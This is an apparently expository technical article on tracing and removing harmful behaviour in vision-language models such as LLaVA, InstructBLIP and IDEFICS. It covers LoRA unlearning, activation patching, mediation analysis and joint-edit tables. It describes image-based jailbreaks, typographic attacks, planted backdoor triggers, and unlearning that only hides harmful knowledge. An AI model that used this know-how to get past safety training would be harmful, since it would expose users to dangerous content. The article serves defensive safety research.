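# Locating unwanted behaviour in vision-language models by editing the vision encoder, the projector and the language backbone

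## The three parts of a vision-language model and what it means to edit them

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about charts, and some robots run on variants that output movements instead of words. Most open VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a connector passes those vectors to the language backbone, and the backbone, an ordinary large language model, writes the answer.

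When a VLM does something its developers do not want, researchers can look for the part responsible by changing one part while freezing the others, or by changing several together. The behaviour is concentrated if changing one small part removes it, and distributed if several parts have to change. Looking for the part responsible can mean asking where an edit can stop the behaviour, where the weights store it, or where in training it came from, and these questions can have different answers for the same behaviour.

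Researchers have run this type of test on different faults: helping with harmful requests, making unsafe robot movements, reacting badly to unsafe images, obeying a hidden trigger, failing to refuse a request that comes with a picture, describing objects that are not there, gender bias, and giving wrong or private facts about what an image shows.

### From picture to answer

LLaVA-1.5 is a good model for tracing an input because it is simple and much of the editing research uses it. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) built it by connecting two existing models, the vision encoder CLIP and the language model Vicuna, with a small new network. CLIP was trained to pull the vectors of matching images and captions together and push those of mismatched pairs apart, not to answer questions.

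Suppose a user uploads a photo of a kitchen and asks whether the stove is on. The encoder takes the picture at 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into squares of 14 by 14, which makes 576 patches. For each patch it puts out a vector of 1,024 numbers, the patch feature. Vicuna's 7-billion-parameter version works with 4,096 numbers per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the patch features do not fit yet. The projector, which is the simplest type of connector, converts them. Garg, Saratchandran and Lucey (2025), in *SineProject*, write it as

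F(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is one patch feature, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and φ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the original LLaVA, which used a single matrix instead. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, adding the second layer raised the score on MME, a test of visual perception, from 1,323.8 to 1,355.2.

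The projector applies the same weights to each patch separately. It has no access to the question, and it cannot combine a knob in one patch with a flame in another. The encoder before it or the backbone after it combines information across patches.

The question takes another route. The backbone's embedding layer looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. *X-LLaVA* (2024) writes out the two routes separately, and they meet only where the two lists of vectors become one sequence. From there on the backbone processes image vectors and text vectors together, layer after layer, and writes the answer one token at a time:

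output = Language(Projector(Encoder(image)), text)

The backbone has 7 billion parameters, the vision encoder roughly 300 million, and the projector about 21 million, or about 0.3 percent of the model. The projector figure is calculated from the layer widths in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which are 1,024 to 4,096 to 4,096. A table in *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) lists 10 million for the projector, which is too few for those widths. It also lists 428 million for the encoder, but that includes the half of CLIP that processes captions, which LLaVA leaves out.

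The order of training matters when tracing where a fault came from. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes how LLaVA's developers first train only the projector, on images with captions, and then train the projector and the backbone together on images with questions and answers. The CLIP encoder stays frozen throughout, so anything it contributes to a fault in LLaVA-1.5 comes from CLIP's own training. The projector's weights come entirely from LLaVA's training.

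### What happens without an image

In a LLaVA-type model, a text-only question does not pass through the encoder or the projector, so the formula reduces to output = Language(text).

No edit to the encoder or the projector can change a model's text-only answers, because text-only prompts bypass both. If a model will explain how to build a bomb in a typed chat, repairing its vision encoder can't stop it. When a model refuses a typed request but complies with the same request about an image, the fault may lie in the encoder, the projector, or the way the backbone processes image vectors. An attacker can also print a request on a picture (a typographic attack), which sends the words through the encoder and the projector.

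The bypass applies only at inference. The second stage of LLaVA's training updates the backbone's weights on examples with images, and the model uses those same weights to answer text-only questions. Training on images can therefore change how a model responds to text alone.

### Connectors other than a projector

*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, which all have backbones from the LLaMA family but use different connectors.

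InstructBLIP uses a Q-Former, a small transformer introduced in *BLIP-2* (Li et al., 2023). Its 32 learned vectors, called queries, draw information from the image features through cross-attention, a mechanism by which one list of vectors reads from another. The Q-Former outputs 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, whatever the resolution of the image. CLIP at its lower resolution supplies 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, so the Q-Former passes on roughly a tenth as many numbers. A linear layer then resizes the 32 vectors, which are placed ahead of the text. Li and colleagues call this an information bottleneck, since the backbone receives only the image information that the queries pick up.

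*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) also feeds the text of the question into the Q-Former, so the 32 vectors depend on what the user asks. Without this text, accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with images, fell from 70.4 to 63.4 percent in one version of the model. The change matters for editing because the words of a question about an image pass through the connector in InstructBLIP, but not in LLaVA.

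IDEFICS follows the design of *Flamingo* (2022), which inserts new blocks between the layers of the language model instead of adding image vectors to the text sequence. In each block, cross-attention brings information from the image features into the text vectors. A gate multiplies the output of each new layer by tanh(α) before it is added to the text vectors. Because α starts at zero and tanh(0) is zero, the model at first behaves exactly like the text model it came from, and training gradually opens the gate. IDEFICS has one of these blocks after every fourth layer, according to *OBELICS* (2023), which presents the model.

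Here, a typed question can still pass through some of the connector's weights even without an image. The cross-attention has no image features to attend to, but each block also contains a feed-forward layer that processes each text vector separately.

| Model | Vision encoder | Connector | Language backbone | How image features reach the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | about 300 million | projector, 21 million | 7 billion | 576 vectors beside the text |
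| InstructBLIP-7B | about 1 billion | Q-Former, 188 million | 7 billion | 32 vectors ahead of the text |
| IDEFICS-9B | 630 million | gated cross-attention, 1.4 billion, plus a resampler that condenses the features, 126 million | 7 billion | through blocks inside the backbone |

Editing the connector therefore gives access to 0.3 percent of the weights in LLaVA and about a sixth of them in IDEFICS. Comparisons between the two models need to account for that difference.

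*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) keeps LLaVA's structure of encoder, projector and backbone but uses better components. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a different design in Qwen3-VL, where one module compresses the image vectors and further layers inject visual information into the middle of the backbone, so the connector is no longer in one place.

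Developers also call many current models "natively multimodal", meaning that the models were trained on images and text together from the start, instead of having a visual front end added to a finished text model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives Kosmos-1 as an example. Kosmos-1 still uses a vision transformer to encode images, so the term describes a model's training more than its layout. Joint training makes it harder to tell where a behaviour came from, because there is no earlier text-only model to compare with. Balaji and colleagues name Gemini as a model of this type and warn that their findings may not apply to it.

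### Ways to change a part

The most common edit is fine-tuning, which is simply further training on chosen examples. To confine it, researchers often use LoRA adapters (the name stands for low-rank adaptation). The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, A and B, whose product the model adds to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

The rank r is the number of rows in A and of columns in B, and α sets the strength of the addition (it is unrelated to the α in Flamingo's gates). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, the adapter has about 262,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Balaji and colleagues use this rank and place adapters in the encoder, the connector, the backbone, or both the connector and the backbone, which determines what parts of the model can change. The number of trainable weights is a poor guide to how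 much the behaviour changes, because a small adapter in the right layer can alter many answers.

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove a behaviour or a piece of knowledge and keep the rest. It needs a forget set, the examples whose behaviour should disappear, and a retain set, those whose behaviour should stay the same. For text, Balaji and colleagues took 1,500 harmful prompts with answers as the forget set and 617 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as the retain set. For images they used 1,500 attacks that combine text and pictures, and 1,500 ordinary questions about photographs. Training then lowers this loss:

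L = −η_h · CE(x_h, y_h) + η_r · CE(x_h, y_r) + η_u · KL(p_ref ‖ p_θ; x_n)

CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives a high probability to the answer y after the prompt x. The minus sign on the first term reverses ordinary training, so the model learns to give the harmful answer y_h a lower probability after the harmful prompt x_h. The second term trains it to give a fixed refusal, y_r, to the same prompt. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the edited model, p_θ, have moved from those of a frozen copy of the original, p_ref, on benign inputs x_n. The weights η_h, η_r and η_u are 0.5, 1 and 1.

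The first term has no lower bound because cross-entropy can grow without limit. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by making the harmful answer less probable, which the model can achieve by producing gibberish. The other two terms limit this, but the third does so directly only for inputs like those in the retain set. The loss also depends only on output probabilities, so a model that still stores the bomb recipe but reliably refuses to give it can have a very low loss. Successful unlearning is therefore good evidence of where a behaviour can be stopped, but much weaker evidence of where the weights store it.

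Researchers usually measure the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model goes along with. This rate depends heavily on how the responses are judged. Balaji and colleagues use two judges. The first is a list of 28 refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", and any response containing none of them counts as a successful attack. The second is Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. To check both, three people labelled responses without knowing which model or stage of the experiment each response came from. Measured against those labels, the phrase list caught 72 percent of the unsafe responses, and 69 percent of the responses it flagged were unsafe; it also flagged nonsense. Of the responses Llama Guard flagged, 90 percent were unsafe, but it caught only 51 percent of the unsafe responses, and on models after unlearning it missed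 74 percent. A low ASR from Llama Guard alone can therefore make a repair look better than it is.

Some edits need no further training of the model. If a behaviour goes with a particular direction in the space of a layer's internal values (its activations), researchers can subtract that direction. For an activation h and a direction v of length one, the new value is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Researchers can remove a direction, given by a unit vector v, from a model's activations each time the model runs. They can also build the removal into the weights by replacing a matrix W with W − vvᵀW, so that the matrix's output has no component along v. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* applies this kind of edit to models with a planted trigger.

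The bluntest edit is to replace a whole module. Liu and colleagues did so for ordinary reasons when they swapped LLaVA's encoder for a version of CLIP with higher resolution. As a test of responsibility, a swap has a catch: the next part has to be able to use the new vectors. Unless the new encoder stays close to the old one, the projector needs retraining as well, and the edit to one part has become an edit to two. (Activation replacement is something else: it swaps the internal values for a single run and leaves the weights alone.)

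### Why the location matters

The choice of which part to edit matters because some edits need more computation than others. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) sorts unlearning methods by what they change: all the weights, only the vision encoder, a selected subset of weights, or only the activations at run time. Changing all the weights takes the most computation. But editing the part that needs the least computation may not help, as the text-only bypass shows for typed requests. The choice also matters because developers reuse parts. Dai and colleagues combined one image encoder with four language models, and in such a system a repair inside the language model is lost when someone replaces that model.

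Side effects also depend on the location of the edit, and they can appear in a part that nobody meant to change much. Garg and colleagues trained adapters together with the projector to make LLaVA forget unsafe content. During standard unlearning, the projector's condition number rose by three to four orders of magnitude. This number compares how much a small change of weights moves the output in the most and least sensitive directions, and a very high value makes training unstable. Image vectors and text vectors drifted out of alignment, and the model began to refuse harmless questions as well as harmful ones. Garg and colleagues trace the failure to the projector, but they were training the projector at the time, so the result does not show that editing the backbone alone would do the same damage.

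A repair may not last. Lin and colleagues tried to bring forgotten knowledge back by putting related hints in the prompt, by retraining on data like the forget set, and by retraining on different but related data. They found that many of the unlearning methods had hidden the knowledge without removing it. Edits at run time leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the edit and get the old behaviour back.

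## How researchers test which part is responsible

Suppose a team edits the projector of a vision-language model and the model stops helping with harmful requests. This shows that changing the projector is enough to stop the behaviour, but not that it is necessary, because an edit somewhere else might have worked as well. It also does not show that the model learned the behaviour in the projector.

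The words "sufficient" and "necessary" cause some confusion in this field because much of the literature applies them to a part in its normal state, not to the edit. For example, if changing the projector is sufficient to stop a behaviour, the same result can be described by saying that the projector's normal values were necessary for that behaviour.

### Eight combinations of edits

The vision encoder, the projector and the language backbone can each be edited or left alone, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. In an invented example, a LLaVA-type model complies with 80 percent of a set of harmful requests, and a successful edit reduces this to 5 percent.

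In the chain version, the request is printed on a picture. The encoder has to pick up the words, the projector has to pass them on, and the backbone has to act on them, so the behaviour depends on all three parts. In the two-route version, the user attaches the same picture and also types the request. The picture goes through the encoder and the projector, while the typed words go straight to the backbone, and either route is enough to make the model comply. The backbone edit in this version used only typed requests, so it blocks the typed route but not the picture route.

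| Encoder edited | Projector edited | Backbone edited | ASR, chain | ASR, two routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 80 | 80 |
| yes | no | no | 5 | 80 |
| no | yes | no | 5 | 80 |
| no | no | yes | 5 | 80 |
| yes | yes | no | 5 | 80 |
| yes | no | yes | 5 | 5 |
| no | yes | yes | 5 | 5 |
| yes | yes | yes | 5 | 5 |

A team that edited only the projector of the chain model would see the ASR fall from 80 to 5 and might conclude that the behaviour is concentrated there. A team that edited only the encoder or only the backbone would get the same numbers and might conclude the same about that part. Each edit is sufficient, but none is necessary, because editing either of the other two parts also works.

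When the behaviour has two routes through the model, every single edit fails, so a team that tested only single edits might wrongly conclude that none of the parts matters. The full table shows that the backbone edit is necessary but not sufficient, since every successful combination includes it and at least one other edit. Editing the encoder and the projector together has no effect because both are on the same route.

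An interaction term puts a number on this. Write D for the fall in ASR that an edit produces. For the projector (P) and the backbone (B),

I(P,B) = D(P,B) − D(P) − D(B)

In the chain this is 75 − 75 − 75 = −75, because the two edits do the same job twice. With two routes it is 75 − 0 − 0 = +75. If the edits contributed separately, say 30 points and 45 points alone and 75 together, it would be zero. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use the general form for any number of components. With the encoder (E) included, it becomes

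I(E,P,B) = D(E,P,B) − D(E,P) − D(E,B) − D(P,B) + D(E) + D(P) + D(B)

For the two-route model, the three-way term is −75. The encoder and the backbone have an interaction of +75, and so do the projector and the backbone, but these are the same 75 points counted twice, so the three-way term subtracts them once.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) names these patterns. The chain corresponds to an AND gate, where a behaviour needs all its inputs. The two routes correspond to an OR gate, where one input is enough. An ADDER gate sums its inputs, with no interaction between them.

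Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains the OR problem with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would break the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time would miss both causes. Mueller also notes that nobody had yet found such perfect duplicates in a large language model, where several causes of one effect usually add up and each makes a measurable difference. Real results are therefore unlikely to be as clean as a 0 and a 75.

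An attack success rate (ASR) can't fall below zero, which can distort the measured interaction between two edits. If two unrelated edits each lower an ASR of 80% by 60 points, together they can lower it by at most 80 points, not 120, so the interaction comes out negative only because of this limit. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer to measure differences between logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, because contributions from different components mostly add up on that scale. For refusals, researchers could compare the logits of a refusing and a complying first word.

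### Editing one part at a time

Researchers first measure the unwanted behaviour on requests held out of training, along with the model's ordinary abilities. They then freeze two of the three parts, train the third on the forget set and the retain set, and measure again. They repeat this from the original weights for each remaining part or combination of parts, using the same data and number of steps.

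The result depends on both the part edited and the training method. If the backbone edit in the invented example had used pictures as well as typed requests, it might have closed both routes by itself, and the table would have seemed to show that the backbone alone was responsible. A failed edit is also ambiguous, because the loss may have been too weak or the training too short.

Research on factual knowledge shows that the best layers to edit can differ from the layers that store a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) used causal tracing, a form of activation replacement, to locate facts in language models, then compared those layers with the ones where edits worked. Edits succeeded even at layers that did not store the fact, and the paper concludes that where a fact is stored and where to edit it are different questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*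 (2026) tested three ways of locating facts in two models, LLaDA and Dream. The three agreed with each other in both models, but they matched the best layers to edit almost perfectly in LLaDA (a correlation of 0.98) and poorly in Dream (0.33). *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly weak match for gender bias.

### Replacing activations

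Activation replacement, also called activation patching, needs no training. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example with two prompts that differ only in the landmark, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save one component's activations. Then they run it on the Colosseum prompt, replace that component's activations with the saved ones, and see how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. They repeat this for each component.

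In noising, researchers put values from a corrupted input into a normal run and see whether the behaviour breaks, which shows whether the normal values are necessary. In denoising, they put normal values into a corrupted run and see whether the behaviour recovers, which shows whether those values are sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. With an AND gate, noising either input breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one restores nothing because the other is still corrupted. With an OR gate, denoising either input restores the behaviour, but noising only one breaks nothing because the other still works. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses this difference to sort connections, assigning those that show up only under noising to AND gates and those that show up only under denoising to OR gates. Running both tests can therefore reveal some of what a table of joint edits would.

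Parts in series are harder to separate. In LLaVA, all image information reaches the backbone through the projector's output. If researchers replace that whole output with values from a clean image, the model answers as if it had been shown the clean image, whether the fault arose in the encoder or in the projector. Heimersheim and Nanda note that, in general, restoring a component also restores the results it carries from everything before it. To tell whether the encoder or the projector is at fault, researchers have to edit weights or examine the vectors entering and leaving the projector.

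For images there is also the question of what a corrupted input should be. Adding noise to the whole picture changes everything at once and can give the model an input unlike any in its training. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, change only the region that a question is about, for example by turning a red object green, and keep only cases where the model was right before the change and wrong after it. They then put the clean vectors back at the altered image positions, at one layer of the backbone, and compute

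Δℓ = ℓ(patched) − ℓ(corrupted)

where ℓ is the logit of the correct answer. The average over many questions is the layer's score. Even these local edits were not fully reliable, and Wang and colleagues threw out about 10 percent of the images after checking them by hand.

### Causal mediation

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a change in the input into the part that passes through a chosen component, called the mediator, and the part that bypasses it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to gender bias in GPT-2, a family of text-only language models. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1.

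Let x₀ be the original input and x₁ the changed one, and let z(x) be the value that the mediator takes on input x. Then y(x₁, z(x₀)) is the output measure, here the ratio, when the model reads the changed input but the mediator keeps its original value. The total effect (TE), natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are

TE = y(x₁, z(x₁)) / y(x₀, z(x₀)) − 1

NDE = y(x₁, z(x₀)) / y(x₀, z(x₀)) − 1

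NIE = y(x₀, z(x₁)) / y(x₀, z(x₀)) − 1

each averaged over many prompts. For the nurse, the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The indirect effect is activation replacement under another name, since the prompt stays as it was and only the mediator gets its value from the other run. Many researchers use plain differences instead of ratios. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the general form:

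IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is any measure of the output, z₁ is the mediator's natural value, and "do" means the researcher sets the value directly.

The total effect equals the direct plus the indirect effect only if the two do not interact. Vig and colleagues found that this roughly held for attention heads, the units in each layer that move information between words, but not for single neurons. In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of changing each neuron separately summed to 4.0, while changing them all together gave 112.3. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, but much of it may come from measuring effects as ratios of probabilities. A ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of a difference between logits, so contributions that add in logits multiply in the ratio. The reported effect is the ratio minus one, so 112.3 corresponds to a ratio of 113.3, whose natural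 logarithm is about 4.7, not far from 4.0.

In a VLM, the architecture alone determines some test results. If only the image changes and the mediator is the projector's entire output, the direct effect in LLaVA must be zero, because the image has no other path to the model's answer. The projector would account for 100 percent of the effect even if it only passed information along. If only the typed question changes, the encoder and the projector should account for none of the effect, which is a useful check on the code.

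Zhao and colleagues applied mediation analysis to the vision layers, projector and language layers of several VLMs, and distinguished controlled effects from natural ones. Forcing a layer to take new values changed the output, but the estimated natural indirect effects were close to zero. The effect a layer can have on an answer when its values are replaced may therefore differ from its effect in ordinary use.

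### Probes, weight differences and gradients

Other methods leave the model's behaviour alone and look for signs of where to intervene. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations h of one layer to predict some property:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w and b are the learned numbers, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe can distinguish harmful pictures from harmless ones, the layer contains that information in an accessible form. But the model may never use it, which is one reason Vig and colleagues gave for intervening instead.

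A probe trained on harmful and safe content might just learn to recognise weapons, so Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, labelled examples by whether the model had refused or complied. They used the probe only to shortlist 1,800 to 2,300 of the roughly one million neurons in each model. They then replaced the activation of each of the highest-ranked candidates with its average over safe requests. They counted a neuron as a safety neuron only if this weakened refusal by clearly more than the same treatment did for 300 control neurons.

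Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, argues that VLMs often fail to use information that is present in their activations. When three models gave wrong answers about whether an object was in a picture, applying each model's own output matrix to its middle-layer activations gave the right answer in 68 to 91 percent of cases. Replacing those activations with ones from other examples changed almost none of the answers. This replacement test was weak, however, because Zhang took the new activations from examples with the opposite correct answer. On a yes-or-no question, that is the same wrong answer the model was already giving, so there was little reason to expect a change.

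Researchers can also compare weights before and after training. For each part, they compute the relative change

‖W_after − W_before‖ / ‖W_before‖

where ‖·‖ is the overall size of a matrix. This is conclusive only when the answer is zero, as with LLaVA's frozen encoder. A large change may have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. With LoRA, the adapter is itself the change, and Balaji and colleagues measure its size in their unlearning experiments.

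Researchers need a different kind of test to find where a behaviour came from. They can restore one part's old weights while keeping the new weights elsewhere, and see whether the behaviour disappears, provided the neighbouring parts still work with the restored one. They can also train the model again without the suspect examples, which is more direct but takes a lot of compute. Vig and colleagues made a simpler comparison without retraining, using a GPT-2 small with random weights. Its total effect was 0.12, compared with 112.3 for the trained model, which shows that the bias came from training but not which component learned it.

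Gradient scores rank layers for editing. A gradient gives the rate at which a loss would change if the weights moved slightly, and a simple score for layer l compares the two sets of examples:

r_l = ‖∇_l L_forget‖ / ‖∇_l L_retain‖

A layer has a high ratio when a small change to it would affect the forget set a lot and the retain set only a little. VLA-Forget, an unlearning method for robot models, also chooses layers by scoring them. Such scores are limited because they describe only small changes to the intact model. In the two-route example, slightly narrowing one route changes nothing as long as the other is open, so both routes can score near zero.

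Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect (the effect of removing only that component's contribution) as a component that does nothing.

### Backup components

Backups of this kind exist, at least approximately. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablate one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensates, an effect known as self-repair. This also happened in models trained without dropout, a training method that randomly switches components off, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

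The best-documented case of heads compensating for removed ones is in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model predict "Mary". The model's margin for "Mary" over "John" is 2.57 logits, and Gong and colleagues found that removing all three heads changed it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects, a positive interaction like that in the two-route model.

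Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring each head's effect in the intact model and again after removing the main heads, then ranking heads by how much their effect grows. This ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution score from the intact model. Li and colleagues instead repeat their whole search after silencing the neurons already found. The first of three rounds found only 38 to 78 percent of the neurons eventually identified. In one model, the third round added 30 neurons, after 29 in the second, so there may have been more to find.

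Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything switches on. They varied the strength λ of a main signal in small steps, from its normal value (+1) through no signal (0) to a reversed one (−1), while a model judged statements true or false. The contribution of a later component r followed a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A component with a negative γ_r always pushes against the main signal, and ablation only removes that signal. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between quite well, although Ahmad and colleagues concede that another smooth curve might too.

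Researchers could spot a counterweight in the intact model because it already opposes the behaviour, but they could not see a dormant backup there. In either case, researchers who ablate only one component will underestimate its contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70 percent in the Hydra experiments, which still leaves a visible effect. In all these experiments, researchers looked inside a language model or the backbone of a VLM, so the results don't show how far, for example, a projector can make up for a change in the encoder.

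### Unequal parts, broken models and chance

The parts of a VLM differ greatly in size. With LoRA at rank 32, the two matrices of LLaVA's projector get about 426,000 trainable parameters, while the four attention matrices in each of the backbone's 32 layers get about 33.6 million in total, nearly 80 times as many. If editing the projector fails and editing the backbone works, the reason may be that the backbone had more trainable parameters. The projector also never receives the question, so training it cannot make its output for a given picture depend on what the user asks.

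Researchers can reduce this problem by trying several ranks for each part, or by choosing edits that change the model's answers to harmless inputs by similar amounts. It also helps to compare each edit with an equally strong one elsewhere in the model. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues picked the 16 that were at similar depths to the real set and did about as much damage. Removing those sets identified the backups no better than chance, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the original result.

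An edit that breaks a model can look like a repair, because a content classifier may label nonsense as safe. When Li and colleagues removed 500 directions from a layer's activations in one model, refusals fell by 27 points, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 1,083 percent. The drop in refusals may therefore reflect general damage rather than a change specific to safety. Zhao and colleagues worried that weakening the vision encoder only seemed to reduce gender bias because the model had started answering "no" to everything. Measuring logit differences does not solve this problem. A corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one, so any damage that narrows the gap looks like partial recovery.

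Results can also vary between training runs with different random seeds. The interaction term for two parts combines results from three trained models, so if the ASR has a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, the interaction term has a standard deviation of nearly 9. An interaction of 10 points from single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real effect. Training each of the seven edited combinations five times would take 35 runs.

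Retraining tests for hidden knowledge, like those of Lin and colleagues, need a comparison model that never had the knowledge and is trained briefly on the same examples. If the edited model relearns the knowledge much faster than the comparison model learns it, the edit did not remove all of it.

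## Unlearning harmful answers in three models with different connectors

A language model that refuses harmful requests in text often complies once it becomes part of a VLM and the request comes with a picture. Safety training data that pair harmful requests with images are scarce and slow to train on. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training on text alone would be enough. They reasoned that every input to a LLaVA-type model ends up in the language backbone's input sequence, so all harmful answers must pass through the backbone.

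### Unlearning on text alone

Chakraborty and colleagues put LoRA adapters on the backbones of two LLaVA models and froze the encoder and projector. The forget set was PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of harmful prompts with answers, and the retain set was TruthfulQA. They used the three-term loss that Balaji and colleagues later adopted. They then attacked the models with images, although the training data contained no images.

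The attack success rate (ASR) for LLaVA-1.5, as judged by Llama Guard, fell from 75.7 to 7.5 percent on Jailbreak in Pieces, a set of attacks that pair innocuous text with a picture carrying the harmful content. On a small version of JailbreakV-28K, a broader collection of attacks with images, it fell from 37.5 to 1.8 percent. Three volunteers who did not know which model had written which answer also rated the answers on Jailbreak in Pieces, and by their ratings the ASR fell from 92 to 7.7 percent. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions about photographs stayed at about 68 percent, so it had not started refusing everything with a picture. Its answers to harmless text questions got worse, according to a model that predicts which answers people prefer.

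Chakraborty and colleagues also tried unlearning with images, using FigStep, a set of harmful requests written out in pictures, as the forget set. The ASR on Jailbreak in Pieces fell only to 28.5 percent, and training took 14.7 hours instead of 2.2. They concluded that images bring no benefit, but the comparison favours text because FigStep is small and contains only one kind of attack. When they fine-tuned the model to refuse attacks from the more varied JailbreakV collection, the ASR on Jailbreak in Pieces fell to 7.9 percent, about the same as with text unlearning. They did not try unlearning on that collection. In their discussion, they treat the range of harmful topics in the data as more important than whether the data include images.

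These runs changed only the backbone. They show that editing the backbone is enough to stop most harmful answers in LLaVA, but they don't show whether editing the encoder or the projector would also have worked.

### Twelve edits in three models

Balaji and colleagues compared training different components to unlearn harmful answers in LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS. They trained adapters on the encoder, the connector, the backbone, or the connector and backbone together, for 1,000 steps each. They used their image data, which takes its attacks from JailbreakV.

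They then tested each model on 1,000 other JailbreakV attacks, the image requests in the table below. They also wrote 72 text probes, which are text-only requests, on 12 topics from the forget set, such as explosives and drug synthesis. Each topic has six phrasings, including a direct question, an academic question and a scene for a novel.

The table gives the ASR in percent. The first number in each cell comes from the list of refusal phrases and the second from Llama Guard 4.

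| Model | Part edited | Image requests | Text probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | none | 64.1 / 51.1 | 73.6 / 36.1 |
| | encoder | 59.9 / 45.7 | 73.6 / 36.1 |
| | connector | 41.3 / 36.3 | 73.6 / 36.1 |
| | backbone | 0.3 / 1.9 | 44.4 / 16.7 |
| | connector and backbone | 0.1 / 2.1 | 26.4 / 11.1 |
| InstructBLIP | none | 90.1 / 26.9 | 95.2 / 15.3 |
| | encoder | 26.9 / 17.5 | 96.1 / 16.7 |
| | connector | 83.3 / 38.0 | 100 / 27.8 |
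| | backbone | 0.4 / 0.1 | 2.8 / 2.8 |
| | connector and backbone | 88.5 / 42.0 | 91.7 / 31.9 |
| IDEFICS | none | 76.5 / 28.5 | 100 / 31.9 |
| | encoder | 50.8 / 23.9 | 100 / 31.9 |
| | connector | 3.5 / 6.5 | 100 / 31.9 |
| | backbone | 0.0 / 10.0 | 4.2 / 1.4 |
| | connector and backbone | 0.0 / 4.5 | 36.1 / 18.1 |

In LLaVA, the encoder edit barely changed the response to image requests. The projector edit removed about a third of the successful attacks, which is a lot for a part that holds 0.3 percent of the weights and never receives the request's typed text. Presumably the projector learned to change the vectors of pictures that look like attacks so that the backbone refuses. The backbone edit stopped nearly all of the attacks.

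Balaji and colleagues did not edit the encoder with the backbone, the encoder with the connector, or all three parts together. The ablation in *VLA-Forget* (2026) includes these combinations, but on a robot model. For LLaVA's image requests, editing the encoder as well as the backbone could hardly have lowered the ASR, which was already 0.3 percent with the backbone edit alone. Testing the encoder with the projector would be more useful, because it would show whether changes before the backbone can stop the attacks.

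### Does the behaviour reside in the backbone?

Balaji and colleagues conclude from these results that the representations behind the harmful behaviour are in the language model. They call adapters on the backbone both necessary and sufficient for a repair that carries over to text, and they advise developers not to bother with the encoder or the connector.

Part of their evidence is that no encoder or connector edit made any model safer on the text probes. In LLaVA this result was guaranteed, because a text-only request bypasses both the encoder and the connector. The scores after those two edits match the original ones to the last digit on both judges, which is a useful check on the code but gives no evidence of where the behaviour is located.

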